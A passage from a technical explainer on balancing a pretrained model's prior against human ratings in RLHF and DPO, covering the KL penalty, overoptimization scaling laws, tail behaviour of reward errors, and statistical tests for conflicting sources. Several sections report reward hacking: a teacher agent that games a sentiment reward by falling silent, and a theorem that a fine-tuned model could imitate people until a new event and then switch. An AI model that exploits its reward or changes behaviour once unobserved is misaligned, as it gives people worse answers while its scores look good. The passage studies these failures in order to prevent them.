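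On social judgements, such as whether a reply is rude, helpful or harmful, the evidence favours the pretrained model over a single rater but not over a large and varied group. Pretraining text contains many people's opinions, which may be why ICM predicted a majority view better than training on single opinions did. However, the model's judgement may reflect a more noticeable feature, such as political leaning, rather than the one the developer asked about. If many people from different backgrounds consistently disagree with the model, their ratings are more direct evidence of what people think. On contested political questions, the model's confidence deserves almost no weight.

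Fine-tuning should usually follow the ratings on personal or local preferences. A base model can estimate what most writers would do, but that estimate can't show that one reader wants poems about the sun or that a company's customers prefer short replies.

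## Whether staying close to the reference model prevents reward exploitation

Even when human ratings should override the pretrained model, fine-tuning usually relies on a reward model to represent them. The reward model is trained on a limited number of ratings, so it gets some scores wrong. Reward exploitation means raising the reward model's score without giving people more of what they wanted, or while giving them less. Developers cite preventing this as one of the main reasons for the KL penalty.

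Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer, because the model still writes the kind of text the reward model was trained on. At this stage, training shifts probability from poor answers to good ones. With more training, the model starts to produce answers unlike any that raters compared. The reward model overrates some of these, and training makes those more likely.

### How quality rises and then falls

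*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

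They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The whole gain disappears when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the curve's peak under best-of-n, or about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on samples of up to 60,000.

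If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward would be a fixed share of the score, so quality would keep rising as the score rose. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, for example, that share would be half. The decline in quality therefore suggests that the errors depend on the kind of answer or are not normally distributed.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward at any given distance from the starting model stayed the same. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as early stopping would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, adjusting the penalty coefficient β changes how far the model moves during training but not the gold reward it gets at a given distance.

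The gold model replaces the raters, so the experiment measures departures from the raters' judgement rather than from the truth. Even if training stops exactly at the peak gold-model score, the trained model can still repeat the raters' mistakes.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. When β was low, and so constrained the models only weakly, they usually performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, deteriorated almost immediately. Gao and colleagues'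 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves.

### How much movement the ratings can support

A reward model that has learned from more ratings should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much more. They treat training as picking from many possible answers, whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected gain is then at most

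σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution is only so good. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further adds risk without adding potential gain.

A logarithm grows very slowly. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as many ratings only double the KL budget. If the reward model's scores are also normally distributed, the best model under the penalty has a divergence proportional to 1/β², and β should fall by just 29%. (Aouad and colleagues do not convert their result to β.)

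Their experiments covered that range of M, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The best achievable gain grew as the square root of log M (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model, and their simulated raters made only random errors.

### One rare answer with a huge score

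*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens if a few of the reward model's errors are enormous. It models the reward as V + X, where V is what people want and X is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly large values of X become rare. X is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

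Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward model gives one worthless answer a huge score and every other answer 0. Training makes the worthless answer just common enough to raise the average reward by about 10 points. The cost depends on how rare that answer was in the reference model:

| Mistaken score | New probability | KL cost if the old probability was 1/score² (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−score) (light tail) |
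|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

When reward errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average reward shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, while almost all the answers people see are unchanged and no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. When the tail is light, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward.

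A larger β does not solve the problem either. By the exact solution given earlier, the worthless answer gets more than half of the probability when β is below its score divided by log(1/old probability). With the light tail, that threshold is 1 for any score. With the heavy tail, it is about 72 for a score of 1,000 and 4,300 for a score of 100,000, so no fixed β is large enough for every possible error.

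Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring string they found was only about 2 points above the average, and Llama would almost never write it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The researchers found no catastrophic errors of this kind, but with more than 10^2000 possible strings, their search can't rule out a worse one.

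Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. Without independence, the result can fail. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this sort explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

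### A reference model that is unsure what people would do

Anchoring to the reference model also relies on that model giving bad behaviour a very low probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained to predict people has to spread probability over several actions when its data doesn't settle what they would do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the predictor has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. A fine-tuned model that copies the predictor will take the action 1% of the time, and its KL divergence will be zero from the predictor but infinite from the people.

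Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every possible program and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. For any program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that imitates them until some new event occurs and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two make identical predictions until the event, so no record of earlier behaviour can distinguish them. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor gives the longer program a probability of at least 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A fine-tuned model can therefore wait for the event and then switch, and its total KL divergence from the predictor will be at most 20 × log 2, or about 14 nats, however long it runs afterwards.

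More data barely helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

No real language model is an ideal predictor, so a further experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. In a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student, a fine-tuned agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a small sentiment model's score for how positive the student's replies were. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

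When the teacher agent was allowed to diverge from the reference model, Mixtral, by 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences accounted for much of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. A limit of 10 nats can allow an agent to always do something that the reference model does in about one in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

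In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as common. The divergence per token was lower, which would have made these runs look safer, so developers should monitor the total divergence. The experiment used a single crude reward and did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple to describe.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of people gives it, and use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If three plausible models gave an action 5%, 1% and 0%, it would get 0%, and a model fine-tuned within any finite KL budget could never take that action. Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to build such a reference model.

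### Collapse in long training runs

A model can deteriorate in a similar way even when its reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024, competition problems kept for validation, peaked and then fell. They attribute this to shortcuts that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

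Training resumed from the best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model for a KL penalty. When the penalty's coefficient β was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it only delayed the decline in accuracy. When β was 1, accuracy stopped falling but also stopped improving.

Their explanation depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new model's answers, so it only lightly penalizes dropping answers that the reference model used to give. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and training reduces the second method to one answer in a million. The reverse KL is 0.69 and would still be 0.69 if the second method vanished. The forward KL is 6.2 and would grow without limit as the second method became rarer. In the experiment, raising β drastically reduced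 the reverse divergence but reduced the forward divergence much less.

ARMOR drops the penalty. For each problem, it adds one correct answer from the reference model to the group of answers the new model learns from, so it needs a reliable way to check answers. It also applies the training objective to a mixture of the two models, which permits larger steps where the reference model gives an answer high probability. With ARMOR, training continued for at least 200 more steps without the collapse. On AIME 2025, which Huang and colleagues did not use to choose checkpoints, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 28.1% to 34.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

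Falling scores as a model moves away from its reference model are not enough to show that it has exploited its reward, because forgetting can also lower scores. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school maths. Safety and helpfulness both declined as the models moved away from their safety-trained versions, and helpfulness dropped sharply at a distance of around 0.3 nats per token.

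### Replacing the KL divergence

Developers have tried many substitutes for the KL penalty, but Lambert observes that most disappear by the next generation of models. The substitute with the strongest theoretical support is the chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio π(y)/ρ(y) over the new model's answers and subtracts 1, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. Chi-squared therefore penalizes a 10,000-fold increase in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does.

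In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row of the table, so exploiting rarer and larger errors no longer requires less divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a model's average error can exceed the reference model's by at most the standard deviation of the errors under the reference model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This guarantee fails if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

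In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) change one line of DPO, replacing log(π/ρ) with π/ρ + log(π/ρ). They prove that the resulting model competes with any model whose answers the preference data cover well and is never much worse than the reference model, a guarantee that DPO lacks. Their proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so the guarantee protects against having too few ratings but not against mistakes that raters share.

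Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also arrive at the chi-squared divergence, but by a different argument. They assume only that the reward model's scores correlate with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour, and prove that a chi-squared penalty then guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. A stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, the chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

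On a conflict pair, this protection also discourages good corrections. With a reference margin of −3, raising the probability of the raters' choice from 4.7% to 90% incurs a penalty of 2.4 under KL and 16 under chi-squared. The steeper chi-squared penalty applies equally to an exploited error and to a good correction that the reference model gave a low probability.

Other divergences can be worse than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family that includes divergences related to chi-squared and total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a cap on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward. This holds even if the reference model imitates trustworthy people perfectly.

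### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble attacks the errors directly. The developer trains several reward models and distrusts an answer on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers the common ways of combining their scores:

effective reward = −β × log( average of e^(−r/β) )

Suppose that four reward models give one answer scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and give another answer 2 each. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2, but the second has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. At β = 1, the formula gives the first answer 1.3 and the second 2, so the second ranks higher. As β grows, the formula approaches the plain average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from the reference model should therefore also penalize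 disagreement among the reward models more heavily.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also reduces the reward where human annotators disagree. Neither kind of discount catches a mistake that all the raters share, because every reward model learns it. Ensembles also take more compute to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a single reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty led to a large divergence from the reference model and much worse answers. The paper concludes that the penalty was unnecessary with the pessimistic reward model. This suggests that much of the penalty's benefit in ordinary RLHF comes from compensating for reward models that overrate unfamiliar answers.

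### Stopping at the peak

If a KL penalty acts like early stopping, a developer could leave it out and stop training when quality peaks. The reward model's score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs another signal for when to stop. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes warning signs inside the network, such as outliers in a compressed representation of the answers. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes another warning sign, a rapid loss of "energy" in the model's final layer.

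*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a detector of this type on Llama2-7B. Stopping training when the detector raised an alarm gave a higher win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, than using the same reward model with a KL penalty.

*EvalStop* (2026) instead uses outside evaluations, ending a run when scores fall several times in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. It cut short only 1.5% of healthy runs, but all the runs were simulated, with exploitation modelled on Gao and colleagues' curves. In practice, the outside evaluations must also be free of the raters' errors, which OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o update was not.

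## How to tell a bad prior from bad data

HyPO and Selective DPO treat disagreement between a model and the ratings in opposite ways. When the reference model conflicts with the rating on a pair, HyPO ignores the model and keeps the rating. Selective DPO throws out the ratings that a trained model predicts worst. Both beat plain DPO on versions of the same dataset, UltraFeedback, with β at 0.01, which suggests that disagreement doesn't always mean the same source is wrong.

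This is partly because the two papers measure different things. Yuan and colleagues use the reference margin, while Gao and colleagues use held-out loss, which depends on how far training on other ratings moved the model towards the rater's choice. The loss can therefore be low even when the reference model strongly disagrees with a rating.

Two invented pairs show the difference at β = 0.01:

| | Reference margin | Margin after training on other ratings | Held-out loss | HyPO | Selective DPO |
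|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | −300 | −100 | 0.13 | Ignores the reference model | Keeps the pair |
| Pair 2 | +50 | −100 | 1.70 | Same as DPO | Probably drops the pair |

The rating on pair 1 fits the other ratings but conflicts with the reference model, perhaps because the preferred answer is much longer. The rating on pair 2 agrees with the reference model but conflicts with the other ratings. HyPO and Selective DPO could both be right about these pairs.

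HyPO and Selective DPO conflict only on pairs that both flag, where HyPO trains harder on the rating and Selective DPO discards the pair. Yuan and colleagues found a negative margin on about 45% of pairs even with a preference-trained reference, and Gao and colleagues dropped half of their data. If the two signals were unrelated, they would overlap on about 22% of pairs. Both methods' gains could come from the pairs outside that overlap.

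A high held-out loss is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues recorded when each of 300 test pairs became reliably correct during training, in 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data. The order was much the same each time, so some pairs are consistently hard. Training on hard pairs harmed the models, even when the researchers changed the learning rate or mixed random pairs into each batch. The harm was greater with UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than with a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the difficulty, although reversing the labels on the hardest pairs did not help.

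### Tests for prior-data conflict

Statisticians have formal tests for whether a prior and new data disagree. In 1980 George Box proposed using the prior to predict the data. Averaging the model's predictions over the prior gives the prior predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible result. An observed result that is very improbable under this distribution suggests that the prior and the data conflict.

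Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, apply this idea only to the part of the data that carries information about the unknown quantity, such as the number of responders when estimating a response rate. Their p-value is the total prior predictive probability of all counts no more probable than the observed one. In their example, the prior is Beta(5, 20), so the expected number of successes in ten attempts is about two. Nine successes give a p-value of 0.0001, and one success gives 0.74.

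For the invented trials, with the earlier trial's Beta(31, 71) as the prior, the p-value is 1 if 12 of 40 new patients respond, 0.027 if 20 respond and 0.00002 if 28 respond. Penn's (2026) guide to the statistics package bayprior, *Prior-Data Conflict Diagnostics*, classifies a p-value below 0.05 as mild conflict and one below 0.0027 as severe. Penn adds that a higher p-value does not show that the prior and the data agree, because the test has little power in small samples.

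The same test could work on ratings, though these statisticians do not apply it that way. Suppose a predictor based on reference margins, like the one in the robust mixture, gives each of 20 labels on a topic a 70% chance of favouring the reference model's choice. If only eight favour it, the p-value is about 0.006.

*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measures how far the data move the analyst's beliefs. It compares the KL divergence between prior and posterior with the divergence that data drawn from the prior's predictions would produce. A developer could copy this by generating artificial labels from the reference model's preferences, training on them, and checking whether training on the real labels moves the model much further.

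None of these tests shows which source is wrong. Penn lists three possible causes of a large conflict: a badly chosen prior, anomalous data or a wrong model. Yet every response in a companion guide, *Robust, Sceptical, and Power Priors* (Penn, 2026), changes the prior, as dynamic borrowing does. The guide recommends a robust mixture with more weight on the vague component for mild conflict, and a sceptical prior centred on no effect for severe conflict.

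Even the size of the discount can depend more on the rule than on the data. In one of Penn's examples, 12 of 40 patients responded in the earlier trial and 18 of 50 in the new one. A rule based on a target Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data, set a0 to 0.05. A rule that picks the largest a0 that produces no detectable conflict set it to 1.

Evans and Moshonov advise analysts to test the sampling model before testing the prior. The sampling model describes how the data arise for each possible value of the unknown quantity, and if it is wrong, testing the prior makes no sense. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) follows the same order and notes that analysts can also test parts of a prior separately to find where it fails.

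That order is sensible, but it does not detect bias that raters share. A sampling model fails the test only when the data would be surprising for every possible value of the unknown quantity. If a confident tone leads 16 of 20 raters to choose Luganville, a model in which 80% of raters prefer Luganville fits perfectly. The ratings pass, then conflict with the prior, and the analyst revises a prior that was correct. More ratings would not reveal the mistake, because with unlimited data the p-value depends only on how improbable the apparent rate was under the prior.

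### Changing the weight on each source

In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power slightly above or below 1 and record how the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood. Scaling the likelihood is like having more or fewer observations. They count a posterior as sensitive if doubling the power would shift its mean by roughly 0.3 standard deviations or change its spread by a similar amount.

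| Sensitive to the prior | Sensitive to the data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data contain little information relative to the prior |

In one example, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, using the same prior for the effect of each. Only the effect of wrist size was sensitive to both the prior and the data. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a prior that was vague for the other measurements was restrictive for wrist size. After they rescaled the priors, the estimated effect of wrist size moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

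The KL-penalised solution lets us run the same test on a preference pair by hand. The log-odds of the raters' choice are

a × reference margin + b × log(s / (1 − s)) / β

where s is the share of raters who chose it, and a and b normally equal 1. With a margin of −3, 70% of raters in favour and β at 0.5, the raters' choice has a probability of 21%. Doubling a lowers it to 1%, while doubling b, which is the same as halving β, raises it to 60%. The two changes push in opposite directions, so the sources conflict.

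This test is more even-handed than dynamic borrowing because it doesn't assume that the prior is at fault. It also leaves the choice to the analyst. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop. A developer who lowers β until the conflicts disappear makes this mistake. Kallioinen and colleagues changed the body-fat prior because it was unintentionally restrictive, and say that changing a prior based on real knowledge might have been wrong.

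### The source with heavier tails loses

When two sources are far apart, the shape of their distributions determines which one the estimate follows. A distribution has heavy tails if values far from its centre still have a noticeable probability. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) traces the use of heavy tails to resolve conflicts to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and a formal theory of it to Philip Dawid in 1973.

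Suppose a prior puts a quantity near 0 and the data put it near 2 or near 10, both with a scale of 1. The table gives the resulting estimate when both distributions are normal, and when one of them is a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. (The numbers are worked out here for illustration.)

| Data centred at | Both normal | Heavy-tailed prior | Heavy-tailed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
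| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

With two normal distributions, the estimate falls halfway between the sources, at a value that is very unlikely under either. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, call such a compromise unrealistic. If one source has heavy tails, the estimate stays near the other, and the heavy-tailed source loses some or all of its influence as the gap widens. The observations are identical in all three columns, so the differences between the estimates come entirely from the assumed distributions. O'Hagan and Pericchi add that the proofs do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

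The robust mixture includes a vague component that gives its prior a heavy tail, and it treats the new data as ordinary, so only the prior can be discounted when the two conflict. RE-PO does roughly the reverse. It assumes any label could be wrong, which limits how much each one can count.

An analyst can also account for the chance that either the model or the raters are wrong. Suppose each rater is normally right 80% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that a question misleads raters, in which case each is wrong 80% of the time. If five raters all choose Luganville over Port Vila, a calculation that ignores the chance of a misleading question multiplies Luganville's odds by 4^5, or 1,024. Including that chance reduces the factor to nearly 9, and it can't exceed 9 however many raters agree. A well-calibrated model's confidence in Port Vila would then fall from 95% to 68%, or from 60%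 to 14%.

In this example, if all raters disagree with the model's answer, fine-tuning should keep it only if the model's confidence was above 90%, the chance that the question does not mislead raters. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the raters are right or share a mistake, so we can't use them to estimate the 10% chance that the question is misleading.

### When a conflicting label is probably wrong

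For a question with two possible answers, a conflict means that exactly one source is right. Let m be the model's accuracy and r the raters' accuracy on that kind of question. If their errors are independent, the chance that a conflicting label is wrong is

m × (1 − r) / ( m × (1 − r) + r × (1 − m) )

If raters are right 80% of the time, a label that conflicts with the model is wrong 23% of the time when the model is 55% accurate, and 69% of the time when it is 90% accurate. The chance is 50% when the model and the rater are equally accurate, so, as in the earlier illustration, the label is more likely to be wrong than right only if the model is more accurate than the rater.

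This threshold holds even when the errors are not independent. Let c be the share of questions that both sources get wrong. The model is right and the raters are wrong on 1 − r − c of all questions, and the reverse is true on 1 − m − c, so the model is right in more of the conflicts whenever m is above r. Shared errors do change the percentages. With m at 90% and r at 80%, independent errors would make c 2%, and the label would be wrong in 69% of conflicts. If c were 8%, the label would be wrong in 86% of them. Questions that both sources get wrong never appear as conflicts, so resolving every conflict correctly would still leave those errors in place.

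The accuracies have to be specific to the topic in question. A model that is 95% accurate on half the topics and 55% accurate on the other half averages 75%, which is worse than raters who are 80% accurate. Fine-tuning should still favor the model in most conflicts on the topics where it is 95% accurate.

### What two sources cannot reveal

Developers can observe how often the model and the raters agree, but agreement alone does not reveal their accuracies. With independent errors,

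agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − r)

Suppose they agree on 68% of pairs. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Model's accuracy | Raters' accuracy | Agreement | Conflicting labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 68% | 89% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 70% | 95% | 68% | 11% |

A developer who believed the first row would discard the conflicting labels, while one who believed the last row would discard the reference model's preferences. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would estimate the 68% more precisely but would not rule out any of the three rows.

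### Adding a third source

A third source is evidence about the right answer that comes from neither the pretrained model nor the ordinary raters, such as a reference work or an expert with time to check. It can break the tie even if it is sometimes wrong. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how in weak supervision, where developers replace hand-made labels with several noisy sources.

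Code the two possible answers as +1 and −1. Multiplying a source's answer by the true answer gives +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so the average of this product is 2 × accuracy − 1. Call this average the source's score. Multiplying two sources' answers together gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The true answer multiplied by itself is always 1, so if the errors are independent,

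2 × agreement − 1 = (score of one source) × (score of the other)

The left side is observable. Two sources give one equation with two unknown scores, but three sources give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose the third source agrees with the model on 86% of pairs and with the raters on 66%. Then

- model × raters = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36
- model × third source = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72
- raters × third source = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

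Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves the square of the model's score:

0.36 × 0.72 / 0.32 = 0.81

The model's score is 0.9, which means an accuracy of 95%. The same steps give 70% for the raters and 90% for the third source. If the third source had instead agreed with the model on 66% of pairs and with the raters on 86%, the model's accuracy would have been 70% and the raters' 95%.

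The method needs a moderate number of shared questions. With these accuracies, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 5 points for 100, using a standard approximation. When there are more than three sources, Fu and colleagues solve every suitable group of three and take the mean or median of the results.

The equations fix the size of each score but not its sign. Accuracies of 5%, 30% and 10% would produce the same agreement rates as 95%, 70% and 90%. *Embroid* (2023) resolves this by assuming that every source beats chance, which is doubtful for raters on questions that mislead them. Here we need to know only that the third source beats chance, because the raters' agreement with it then shows whether their accuracy is above or below 50%. For example, raters who were right 40% of the time would agree with a 90% accurate source on only 42% of questions.

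Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' theorem combines the three answers on each pair. If the model's answer is Port Vila and the other two answers are Luganville, the odds on Port Vila are (95/5) × (30/70) × (10/90), or about 0.9, which is close to even. If the third source's answer is Port Vila instead, the probability of Port Vila is almost 99%.

### Older versions of the idea

The general method dates from 1979, when Dawid and Allan Skene tried to infer patients' true answers from several recorded ones. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that their model treats the true answer as hidden and assumes that annotators' answers are independent given that true answer. The original procedure alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each annotator's error rates. Fu and colleagues' direct solution avoids this repetition.

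Dawid and Skene also let a rater's accuracy depend on which answer is right. The product rule above assumes a single accuracy for each rater, so its estimates would be misleading if raters were 90% accurate when the correct answer sounds confident and 40% accurate when it sounds hesitant. The simplest remedy is to solve the equations separately for those two kinds of pair. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to estimate the two accuracies directly when the share of each answer is known.

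Medical and veterinary researchers have the same difficulty when no test for a disease is reliable enough to serve as the truth. The Hui-Walter method needs only two tests, provided that researchers use them in two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its assumptions:

- the disease is more common in one population than in the other
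- each test is equally accurate in both populations
- the tests' errors are independent once the disease status is known.

The second population supplies the missing equations. Each population gives three independent proportions, since the proportions for the four combinations of results must add up to 100%. Together, the two populations give six proportions for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the frequency of the disease in each population.

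For preference data, the tests could be the model and the raters, and the "disease" could be that the more confident answer is correct. The developer would need two sets of pairs, with the more confident answer correct more often in one set than in the other. The raters would also have to be equally accurate in both sets, which is hard to defend if the sets cover different topics, so a third source is usually safer.

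### How shared errors mislead the calculation

All these methods can fail if two sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model is really 70% accurate and the raters 80%. The developer chooses a second language model as the third source. It is also 70% accurate, and because it learned from much the same text, the two models give the same answer 90% of the time. Each agrees with the raters on 62% of pairs. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 95% for both models and 63% for the raters, so the developer discards the raters' feedback even though it is more accurate.

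A second crowd with the raters' misconceptions would bias the result the other way, in the raters' favor. Any third source that resembles one of the first two makes that one look better than it is.

Medical researchers know this problem well. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that different tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same biomarker, and that ignoring the resulting dependence biases estimates of their accuracy. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of them measured the same biological process, so the model included a term for their shared errors.

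With three sources, there is no equation left over to check independence. A fourth source provides a check. Number the sources 1 to 4 and write g12 for 2 × agreement − 1 between sources 1 and 2. If all errors are independent,

g12 × g34 = g13 × g24 = g14 × g23

Suppose the example with two similar language models also includes an independent expert who is right 90% of the time. Pairing the two models with each other, and the raters with the expert, gives 0.8 × 0.48, or 0.38. The other two ways of pairing the four sources each give 0.08. The mismatch shows that two sources share errors, but they could be the two models or the raters and the expert. The developer has to decide which is more plausible. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) looks for groups of sources with shared errors automatically, but acknowledges that different explanations can fit its general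 model equally well.

Comparing sources can't reveal a mistake that they all make, so a third source has to get its answers in a different way from the model and the human raters. A government website or an atlas is suitable for the capital of Vanuatu, a calculation for arithmetic, and a test program for code. An expert working from memory is less suitable because they may have read the same mistaken sources as everyone else.

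### Reading the pattern of conflicts

A developer can also learn something by improving one source and watching the conflict rate. From the product rule, the share of pairs in conflict is

( 1 − (2m − 1) × (2r − 1) ) / 2

If raters become more accurate, conflicts become rarer when the model is right more than half the time, and more common when it is right less than half the time:

| Model's accuracy on the topic | Conflict with raters at 70% | Conflict with raters at 90% |
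|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 18% |
| 60% | 46% | 42% |
| 30% | 58% | 66% |

If raters are nearly perfect, the rate at which they disagree with the model is roughly the model's error rate. Paying experts to re-rate a sample with sources at hand can therefore show how accurate both the model and the ordinary raters are.

The same reasoning applies to model size. If larger models are more accurate on a topic, they should conflict less with raters who do better than chance. A conflict that grows with size means that either the raters do worse than chance or the larger models are less accurate, perhaps because they have learned a popular misconception more thoroughly. In the Selective DPO experiments, larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, which is closer to a conflict that shrinks with size.

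These results suggest the following procedure for a set of conflict pairs. It combines the published tests with the calculations above, and its thresholds would need trials on real data.

1. Separate facts from preferences, and follow the ratings on preferences.
2. Remove conflicts about wording. Sample many answers from the base model and group them by meaning, or at least correct the reference margin for length.
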